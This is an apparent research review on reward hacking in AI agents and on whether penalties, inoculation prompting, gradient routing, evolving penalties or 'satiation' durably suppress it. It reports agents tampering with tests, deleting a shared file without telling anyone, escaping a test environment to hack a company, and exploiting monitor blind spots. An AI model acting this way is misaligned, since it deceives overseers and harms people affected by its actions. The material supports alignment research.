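| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with a score, or if it reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

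A rate of 0.8% is strong evidence that developers can make cheating rare across a variety of tasks they haven't seen. Rates can vary widely even within one company, and Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The tracker can't show how much penalties contributed to these results. A developer could get the same low rate by fixing the environments that rewarded cheating, so the model never learned to cheat. Anthropic wrote in September that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove such environments.

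A low measured rate of cheating also depends on what the test can detect. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations of leading models, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Even rare cheating can be serious. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic also had cybersecurity incidents, and later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a test in which the agent has to break into a system, but a deliberate mistake in the setup leaves it no permitted way to succeed.

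## How easily suppressed behaviour returns in language models

A model that hardly ever cheats may start cheating again after only a few hundred more training examples. This matters because developers usually keep training a model after fixing a fault, to teach it new skills, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. By the strictest standard, negative feedback has worked only if the model relearns the behaviour no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

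### Measuring return

Researchers usually test suppression by training the model further and tracking how often the old behaviour appears. Retraining on examples of the behaviour measures how quickly it can return, while retraining on harmless data imitates what developers would normally do next. He et al. used both methods and call any return of the behaviour *reactivation*.

The fast return of a suppressed behaviour is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose training on 500 examples of cheating raises a suppressed model's cheating rate from 5% to 40%. If the same training has the same effect on a model that never cheated, then cheating is just easy to learn. If that model reaches only 10%, the suppressed model has retained some of what it learned before suppression.

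Both models should also have gone through the same suppression training. Training on safe answers may protect any model against later bad examples, which could hide the effect of an old habit. The models should start with the same rate of misbehaviour, because one that still misbehaves a little has a head start. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), models relearned forgotten facts faster than controls with a different history. Their head start was larger than this advantage, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the head start.

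Many studies measure how much a model recovers after retraining without comparing it to a model that never saw the data. For example, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings accuracy back close to the original model's, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy before retraining from its accuracy afterwards.

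The comparison is unnecessary if harmless training makes a model recall something it could not have guessed. For example, if a model names an invented person whom the new training text never mentions, the name must already have been in its weights. Cheating still requires the comparison, because a model can work out how to cheat by itself.

### A narrow fault and a broad one

He and colleagues built two model organisms. One is the model that picks a planted wrong answer when the prompt hints at it, so its fault depends on a cue. They made the other by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the answers contained hidden security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to eight such questions as misaligned.

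The broad fault has no cue, so the researchers could not write examples that corrected it directly. Instead, they used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. SFT on these cut the misalignment rate to 3.8%. After a short round of SFT, GRPO cut it to 3.2% and PEARL, the researchers' own method, cut it to 1.0%. On the narrow fault, PEARL cut GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate to 2.0%, while gradient ascent left it at 44.7%.

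The researchers then trained the suppressed models on 6,000 harmless maths and coding problems. The narrow fault partly returned in GPT-OSS-20B:

| Method | Cheating before harmless training | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The rate roughly doubled in all three cases, so PEARL ended lowest mainly because it started lowest. All three rates are well below 26.1%, the rate at which the original model followed such hints before anyone taught it to. The increase could therefore be entirely a drift back towards the model's ordinary behaviour rather than a return of the planted habit.

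Harmless training didn't always bring a fault back. In Qwen3-4B, the fault rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5% when harmless training followed SFT, and from 1.6% to 4.0% when it followed PEARL. In the Qwen model that plain GRPO had damaged, the rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. Broad misalignment didn't return either, falling from 3.6% to 0.9% after SFT and then harmless training.

### Training from half-finished bad answers

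PEARL builds on a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. A model might refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to begin with an apology. If someone writes the first few words of a compliant answer for it, the model may continue that answer.

Suppressed behaviour could return because training made the model less likely to start cheating, but not less likely to finish a cheat once it had started. Suppose training cuts the chance that an answer starts towards a cheat from 80% to 2%, but 90% of the answers that start this way still end in one. The overall cheating rate is then 1.8%. If later training raises the chance of a bad start to 30%, the rate rises to 27%. If the original training had also cut the chance of finishing the cheat to 10%, the rate would rise to only 3%.

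Ordinary GRPO rarely trains the model to recover from a bad start, because it trains on answers the model writes from the beginning. When 2% of answers start badly, about 92% of groups of four answers contain no bad start.

He and colleagues therefore supply the bad starts. They sample 50 answers to each question from the misbehaving model and keep the bad ones. During training, they cut a stored answer at a random point and have the model being trained continue from there. For the narrow fault, the model writes four continuations from each of two of these starts, plus four ordinary answers. The grader scores only the new text, and the method compares each continuation only with others from the same start. The update excludes the borrowed text, so the model does not learn to write it from these examples.

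Bad starts alone don't seem to be enough to keep cheating from returning easily. The researchers also tried SFT on the same half-finished answers, each followed by a sentence of regret and a good answer. When they then retrained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples of cheating, its cheating rate rose to 35.4%, about the same as after plain SFT (35.5%), compared with 21.8% after PEARL. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning makes the model find its own way to recover, whereas SFT teaches a fixed recovery.

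PEARL also samples three times as many answers per question as GRPO, which could explain its advantage. To test this for the broad fault, the researchers had GRPO sample the same number of answers. After retraining on 18,000 insecure-code examples, misalignment was 1.5% with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL. PEARL's reward came from the same judge model that measured the results, so the training might have taught the model to score well with that judge. But three other judge models rated no more than 1.4% of its answers as misaligned at any stage.

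Developers can use the method only if they know about the bad behaviour and can produce examples of it. SFT was also more durable than PEARL on Qwen3-4B after 2,000 examples of cheating, perhaps because SFT's training data dealt directly with the cue.

### Relearning compared with a fresh model

For the broad fault, He and colleagues also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never misbehaved in this way, on the insecure code. Its results can be compared with those of the suppressed models. The treatment for one suppressed model had no safety content and trained it to recognize which of two news summaries it had written.

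| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Treated by self-recognition | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |
| Treated by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Treated by SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Treated by SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

None of the suppressed models relearned the fault clearly faster than the original model learned it, and most were much slower. This appears to meet the highest standard, but the original model had not gone through any of the researchers' suppression training. If it had received the same SFT on 500 safe answers, it might have reached only 5% after 18,000 examples. The suppressed model's 14.8% would then be evidence that some trace of the old fault had remained.

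The self-recognition model is partial evidence against this objection. It had a history of misbehaviour and no extra safety examples to protect it, yet its rates after retraining are almost the same as the original model's, which suggests its history made little difference. But a surviving habit should make the biggest difference in the first few hundred examples, and most of that effect could be gone by 2,000. The table comparing the original model with treated ones after 500 examples leaves out the self-recognition model and gives ratings from the three other judges. One of these judges found more misalignment in the SFT-treated model than in the original (13.9% against 5.6%), while the other two found less.

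He and colleagues' table of rates for the narrow fault includes no such comparison. After 2,000 examples of cheating, the SFT-treated GPT-OSS-20B was roughly halfway back to the 70.3% it had reached before treatment. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the cheating returned quickly. The 2026 study comparing five training methods found that SFT erased similar planted habits, but its retraining data contained only correct answers.

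Some studies outside text do include a suitable control. *UNO* (2025) removed one class of image from several image generators, then retrained them on 20 examples of that class. It gave the same examples to a control generator trained from the start without the class. Every treated generator produced fewer images of the removed class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that the same methods can pass the test on one dataset and fail it on another.

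### What stays in the weights

A model's activations and weights can reveal abilities that don't appear in its behaviour. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues examined the internals of small networks before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves existing abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that controls whether the network uses them. A few steps of further training could restore a suppressed ability.

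In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and found that the parts of the network that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged. The training had shifted the activations slightly so that they no longer triggered those parts. The researchers could make the model toxic again by making those parts easier to activate.

Recent evidence comes mostly from research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured which influences inside a network change when it unlearns a fact. Most methods strengthened the influences against the answer much more than they weakened the influences in its favour. Fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions then restored the knowledge in most of the models.

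Training a model on harmless questions can bring back facts it was made to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and made it forget ten of them. They then trained it on harmless questions and checked whether it could give the forgotten authors' full names again. Training on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same form often brought the names back. Training on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, did so much less. Because the names were invented, the model could hardly have produced them after training on other authors unless they had survived in its weights.

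Yoon and colleagues found that data on related topics lost most of its advantage in restoring unlearned knowledge when models trained for the same number of steps on each dataset. In one test, meaningless filler text restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about him did. An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), had concluded that recovery depends on how close the new data is in topic, but Yoon and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. They also found that paraphrasing the target questions in many ways before unlearning made the forgetting more durable.

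Training on harmless data does not always restore what a model has unlearned. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated data did not restore the forgotten material after one type of unlearning, although data close to that material often brought accuracy nearly back to its original level. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, two methods for removing dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge lost 27 and 30 points of their effect after brief retraining. Some other models regained little of this knowledge, but only because the unlearning had wrecked their general abilities.

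Xu and colleagues found one case in which a model seemed to forget permanently without much damage elsewhere, and they describe this outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve. In a more typical case, one of their methods cut a model's accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, but a single pass over that text restored it to about 77%.

Behaviour and internal knowledge may fade at different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels. At each level, a symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three of the six. They never penalized the other three, so this was the mildest kind of negative feedback.

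The networks soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still interpret them. When the researchers replaced an allowed form in the input with a missing one of the same meaning, the activations hardly changed. The ability to interpret missing forms faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how weights move. With the optimizer they used, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. After t updates, the distance it has moved is about

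η × t if every update pushes the same way

η × √t if the updates push in random directions

At a learning rate (η) of 0.0001, a steady push moves a weight by 0.01 in 100 updates, while random pushes take 10,000. At a tenth of that rate, they take 1,000 and 1,000,000 updates respectively. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied η. The time until a network stopped using the missing forms was proportional to 1/η, and the time until it stopped understanding them was proportional to 1/η². A steady push therefore seems to suppress use of the forms, while random drift eventually erases the network's understanding of them.

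In another test, the researchers switched off the pressure against any symbol that was already very unlikely. The networks' understanding of the missing forms faded just as fast, so continuing to penalise a behaviour after it has stopped may do nothing to remove what supports it. Drift eroded this understanding, but pulling the weights back towards their original values could preserve it throughout the run without bringing the behaviour back.

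A transformer trained on English and French showed the same two stages. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French well before the hundredth update. Until about the hundredth update, it could recover French immediately, but after that it relearned French much more slowly. The researchers found the same separation in larger code-writing models only in some cases, and they didn't study reinforcement learning.

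Full erasure may also remove abilities that developers want to keep. The networks that finally lost the missing forms could no longer interpret them in the input. A coding agent that had forgotten test tampering this thoroughly might not recognize it in somebody else's code.

### Renewal

Language models show a counterpart of renewal: a suppressed behaviour can return when the prompt resembles the context in which the model learned it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then on 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful conversation. After the second stage, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template, which resembled the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate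 on ordinary questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

This is a weak form of renewal. A model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same template. The later training on conversation therefore seems to have carried over quite well to the coding context, whereas rats often resume much of their old responding when they return to the first chamber.

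Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training had a much larger effect. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions but 22.3% of the time with the template. This resembles rewarding a rat for pressing a lever in one room while teaching it not to press in another, more than it resembles extinction. The trigger can also be only loosely related to the training data. A model trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish gave misaligned advice 8.7% of the time when told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", but never when the trip was a road trip.

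Old contexts don't always bring back old behaviour. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned networks the first half of a sequence, written partly in the missing forms, and let them complete it. The networks almost always used the allowed forms. Their fine-tuning had not linked the allowed forms to any particular context, so the missing forms may not have signalled a change of context.

### Rapid relearning

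Mice that had stopped licking in response to a tone needed only a few trials to start again. The closest parallel in neural networks may come from *Lost but not erased* (2026), which compared speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another with models that had learned only the second. When both groups were trained on the first language, the models with earlier exposure learned it faster, even though they had seemed to forget it.

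Luo and colleagues also found that, soon after suppression, their network relearned the missing forms at the upper three levels of the grammar much faster than an untrained network learned them. After very long fine-tuning, it kept this advantage only at the top level. The comparison favours the suppressed network, because an untrained one has to learn the entire grammar as well as the missing forms. A network trained only on the allowed forms would be a better baseline. But the heavily fine-tuned network still knew the allowed forms and had lost most of its advantage, so general knowledge of the grammar can't fully explain the faster relearning soon after suppression. The test used a single random seed.

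The evidence is weaker for unwanted behaviour in language models. The broad fault studied by He and colleagues took longer to return than it had taken to develop in the original model, which is the reverse of what happens in mice. But the original model had not gone through the same suppression training, so the comparison is uncertain.

### Resurgence

A test of resurgence has to stop rewarding the replacement behaviour while the old behaviour remains unrewarded. Neither kind of retraining does this, because training on examples of cheating teaches cheating directly, and training on harmless reasoning problems never removes the reward for honest answers.

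*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that comes closer. Researchers would train an open model with human feedback, then reward it only for completing tasks, to see whether the behaviour it learned from the feedback lasts. But if misbehaviour helps to complete the tasks, it would earn reward again, so its return would be ordinary relearning.

The outcome of a strict test, in which nothing earns any reward, would depend on the training method. Suppose a model that once cheated now answers honestly 95% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and gives up 4% of the time. GRPO would leave the model unchanged, because every answer in a group would get the same score. A method with a critic that still predicts reward for honest work would score each honest failure as worse than predicted and make honesty less likely. If honest answers fell to 76% and the other two behaviours gained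 in proportion, cheating would rise to 4.8% without having earned any reward. This resembles the choice theory of resurgence, in which an animal returns to an old lever because the alternative has become worse.

A released model with fixed weights could still show something similar within a single task. After several honest attempts fail, it might fall back on a trick that worked in training. In the study of "task badness", Qwen often tampered with contradictory tests after a run of failures, but the researchers didn't compare models that had and had not earned reward for tampering. A test of resurgence would need that comparison and a version of the task in which tampering also fails.

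## Methods that do more than punish

Renewal and resurgence both follow a change in the conditions under which an animal stopped responding. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent relapse by changing the extinction procedure, with mixed results.

### Making extinction last in animals

An animal that goes through extinction in several places might learn that the cue no longer predicts the outcome anywhere. Lisa Gunther and colleagues found in 1998 that rats showed less renewal of fear after extinction in three contexts than after extinction in one. But when Mark Bouton and colleagues tried this in 2006, using three contexts didn't reduce renewal. In 2009 Brian Thomas and colleagues eliminated renewal by combining several contexts with a very large number of extinction trials. Varying the context can help, but using only a few contexts doesn't work reliably. This fits Anthropic's finding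 that varied safety training corrected misbehaviour that chat training alone had not.

A reminder can also help. In the early 1990s Cody Brooks and Mark Bouton gave rats a brief signal during extinction and again at the test. The signal reduced spontaneous recovery and, in later experiments, renewal. It presumably works by helping the rats remember extinction, so it can't reduce relapse where it is absent. For a language model, the counterpart would be text that accompanied its safety training, and anyone who writes the prompt could leave that text out.

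Reducing the alternative reward gradually can weaken resurgence, as Neil Winterbauer and Mark Bouton reported in rats in 2012. But the old behaviour can return while the reward is getting rarer, as destructive behaviour did in most of the clinical treatments. The long "off" sessions that Shahan and colleagues used worked better in their rats.

### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting uses context in the opposite way. Trainers let the model learn to cheat in a setting it should never encounter again, rather than teaching it to avoid cheating in as many settings as possible.

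The method targets a side effect of mistakenly rewarding cheating. Cheating in ordinary training usually goes against what the model has learned about its designers' wishes, so the reward may reinforce a tendency to act against those wishes as well as the cheating. A penalty prevents this only when the grader catches the cheating.

With inoculation prompting, trainers add a sentence allowing the cheat to the training prompt, and remove the sentence after training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used a sentence that ended "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still cheats and earns its reward, but with permission. If the updates have reinforced doing what the prompt allows, the model has less reason to cheat without permission and no reason to become hostile.

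In Anthropic's 2025 study of production environments, models trained this way still learned to cheat but mostly didn't go on to sabotage research or pursue malicious goals. Jose and Stastny write that this remedy prevented the wider misalignment most reliably of those Anthropic tried. However, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* points out that Anthropic's models still became somewhat misaligned and still cheated after the permission was removed.

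Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in its open models. Jose and Stastny found one in Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

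They also tried giving the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. Evidently it was not enough for the model to approve of cheating when asked, and the permission had to be in the prompt while the model was cheating.

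The evidence on cheating itself is just as uneven. In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with an inoculation prompt and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much weaker effect on coding tasks. Its inoculated models cheated 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the system prompt, and results varied widely between runs. An untreated model cheated 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in its training.

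The wording of the prompt may explain some of this variation. Mallen notes that general permission to cheat worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the particular cheat. Trainers can write such a prompt only if they know in advance how the model will cheat.

Redwood Research also doubts that the effect will survive long training. If the prompt always allows cheating, a model can earn the same reward by cheating regardless of the prompt, which takes less computation. Anthropic found that training for more passes over the data sometimes weakened inoculation.

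It is also unclear whether permission stops reward-seeking from growing. When the prompt encourages cheating and the grader rewards it, a model that follows instructions and a model that seeks reward behave alike and get the same reward, so the updates can't favour either. In the same way, reward couldn't distinguish the agent that ran right and happened to reach the coin from one that sought the coin. This is still better than ordinary training, in which the reward-seeker gets more reward, and Redwood Research accepts that inoculation can make good motives almost as successful as reward-seeking. But the method does nothing to counter reward-seeking in a model that already has it, and removing the permission only gives that model evidence that its grader may have changed.

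### Cheating in neurons that trainers can delete

Gradient routing confines cheating to part of the network instead of to a kind of prompt. Penalties that depend on an imperfect monitor make undetected cheating more attractive, and gradient routing aims to avoid this problem.

This effect can be large under the GRPO formula. For example, a group of eight answers might contain five cheats that the monitor catches, one that it misses and two honest failures. If caught cheats earn 0, like the failures, they get an advantage of −0.38 while the missed cheat gets +2.65, so training strongly reinforces the one cheat that the monitor missed.

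In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged, so all six cheats get the same advantage. They add two sets of new neurons, "forget" and "retain", to every layer and freeze the original weights. When the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the forget neurons. Otherwise, it changes both sets. After training, the researchers delete the forget neurons. To keep the model working after the deletion, they also train it part of the time with only the retain neurons switched on, usually on tasks where it can't cheat.

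The main experiment used the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code* and the model Qwen3-8B. The monitor could detect when the model rewrote the tests to accept anything, but not when it removed the rule about using each number once. With a penalty, the model never used the detectable cheat but used the undetectable one in about 26% of its answers. A developer with only this monitor would have seen no cheating. With gradient routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers before the deletion and in 1.6% afterwards, below its starting rate of 4.7%. The share of problems it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

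Routing worked partly because the model never took up the undetectable cheats. It could already earn full reward with the detectable one, so it had little to gain from finding others. That can't be the whole explanation, because routing also suppressed undetected cheating in some smaller models that used both kinds of cheat throughout training. The forget neurons may have absorbed a general tendency to cheat, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this as weak.

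The penalized model also cheated more on other programming tasks. On a set of LeetCode problems, it cheated in about 39% of answers, compared with 11.5% before training and 9.9% for the routed model. The routed model had an advantage on this test because it practised honestly on LeetCode problems during training. In the original *Countdown-Code* study, where the researchers caught every cheat, penalties reduced cheating on other tasks, so the effect of penalties on other tasks may depend on whether the monitor misses some cheats.

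A larger experiment used supervised fine-tuning on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The monitor had labelled only a fifth of the cheats. After routing, Qwen3-32B didn't cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when a prompt told it to. With that prompt, the untrained model and a model trained on data with every cheat removed each cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, so routing had no clear advantage. Each method was run only once.

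Routing failed in one version of a sorting task where cheating earned reward on only some of the problems. The model couldn't tell which ones, so it tried to cheat on all of them. Because routing leaves the reward for cheating in place, the model never practised sorting, and deleting the forget neurons left it with little skill. Penalties did slightly better here because they made honest sorting worth learning on more of the problems. Inoculation prompting matched routing in a version of the arithmetic game where the model could cheat on only half of the problems.

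Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties lead to undetected cheating, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, not language models.

### Adding penalties as new exploits appear

Another response to a monitor's blind spots is to keep updating the monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tasks with no checkable answer, such as counselling a patient or writing a story. A reward model grades the answers, and training against such a model for too long usually raises the scores it gives while the answers get worse.

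Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers along with their scores. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour for no good reason, and it can add one new penalty to a list. A judge model then checks every answer against the list, and the training reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when none of the answers being checked triggers it any more.

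Without penalties, counselling quality peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With evolving penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties also raised the final score for story writing from 54.8 to 60.5. By the end of training, the model trained without penalties used the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt.

Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. The most common ones became much rarer but continued at a low rate until training ended, as one would expect from the arithmetic of penalties. At that point, counselling replies still triggered almost two of the discovered penalties on average, compared with more than four without the method.

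The method can act only on a habit that has already appeared. Under ordinary training, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, it rose just as fast until the list included a penalty explicitly for this opening. The earlier penalties had not discouraged the new habit at all, so the model had learned a series of separate prohibitions.

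A rare exploit could escape notice for some time. The proposing model samples 16 prompts, with two answers to each, and must find evidence of a habit in answers to at least two of the prompts. If a habit appears independently in 10% of answers, a sample will contain enough evidence about 84% of the time, but if it appears in 1% of answers, this falls to about 4%. The delay hardly matters for an annoying turn of phrase, but a single serious act of sabotage could do its damage before anyone writes a rule against it. A reward-seeker could also use each new penalty as information about its grader and look for behavior that isn't yet penalized.

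### Rewarding good conduct

A penalty makes one behavior less likely but doesn't control which behaviors become more likely in its place. Trainers can address this by rewarding the conduct they want, in the hope that the model will learn to behave well in general. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it broadly misaligned, which suggests that the effects of good training might generalize too.

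In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, along with criteria for grading the answers. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

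These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model trained for just as long on ordinary data. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

To see how far the effect spread, the researchers trained another model only on conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which was still far from perfect.

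The reward mattered more than the conversations, since rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%) and in everyday chat (2.7% against 1.5%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only questions that both models answered were counted.

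The training also made the model harder to push towards bad behaviour. A prompt to give poor medical guidance cut the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained on good conduct fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336, and that model responded as well as the ordinary one to a prompt to give careful guidance.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The score of the model trained on good conduct fell by 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

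These are the broadest improvements any of these methods has produced, but a reward-seeker could have learned the same behaviour to get the reward. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. The smaller gain could mean that some of the good behaviour depends on the model recognizing tests, or that ordinary requests leave less room for improvement. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out the first explanation.

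### Giving a reward-seeker what it wants

If penalties leave the desire for reward intact, developers could try satisfying it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a desire to hunger. Almost anyone will steal if that is the only way to eat, but hunger doesn't stop someone from being a good person when food is easy to get. A desire for high scores would also be easy to satisfy, because giving a high score takes a developer almost no resources.

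Developers would run honest experiments to find out what the model wants and how much of it is enough. They would look for a benefit that the model values about as much as a 99% chance of getting whatever it wants most among the things that are easy to provide. They would then provide this benefit after every task unless they caught the model undermining their control. If the model wants its training program to register a high reward, they can calculate the update that this reward would produce and apply it to a copy of the model that they never use.

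Suppose a model can't pass a set of tests honestly. If passing earns 1 and both failing and getting caught earn 0, a reward-seeker has a reason to cheat whenever it has any chance of escaping detection. Now suppose the model is guaranteed a reward of 1, gets a bonus of 0.02 for passing, and loses both if caught cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught is below 2%. In the κ model of wanting, this is like feeding the animal so that it wants the reward less, without trying to make it forget the lever.

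Redwood Research sees several ways the plan could fail. The desire for reward may be what keeps a model working after its code has repeatedly failed the tests, so a satisfied model could become lazy. Satisfying a harmless desire could also leave a more dangerous ambition to drive the model's behavior. The model also has to believe the promise of guaranteed reward, and the late o3 checkpoint, which often dismissed warnings about audits as bluffs, could dismiss that promise too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of this kind, it generally denied having such preferences.

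A payment also does nothing about cheating by reflex. For this reason, Redwood Research has proposed giving models a "spillway" motivation before reinforcement learning begins. This motivation combines a desire to score well on the current task with a readiness to believe developers who say that the score is already guaranteed. Training errors would then strengthen this desire instead of a worse one, and developers could satisfy it after release. The proposal deliberately strengthens the disposition that penalties are meant to remove, and Redwood worries that the desire could displace a model's better motives.

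No experiment has yet tested payments to a trained reward-seeker. The nearest evidence comes from Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, who gave small reinforcement learning agents needs that they could satisfy. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, and each need had a level h that started at 0.5. The drive was

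D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and any fall in D counted as reward, on top of the reward for reaching the goal. Over a whole episode, the rewards from needs add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so they can never exceed 0.75.

Even with a limit like this, agents that also had an action that reset all their needs to zero learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Greed doesn't explain the failure, because an agent that resets its needs once or twice and then reaches the goal earns at least 1.46, about twice what it could get by ignoring the goal. The agents never discovered this strategy. Their actions stayed close to random, and although they usually picked up the key, they opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes.

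These agents controlled their own satisfaction and received it while they were still learning, whereas under Redwood's plan developers would control it and the models would already have their skills. If a satisfied model gets lazy, Redwood suggests training it a little more so that it works hard again. The result is more relevant to this suggestion, because a reward that is easy to satisfy could interfere with that training even if the model would get more reward by working.

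In this case a small penalty solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, the agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in all 20. Seven of those 20 agents still used the reset at least once per episode on average.
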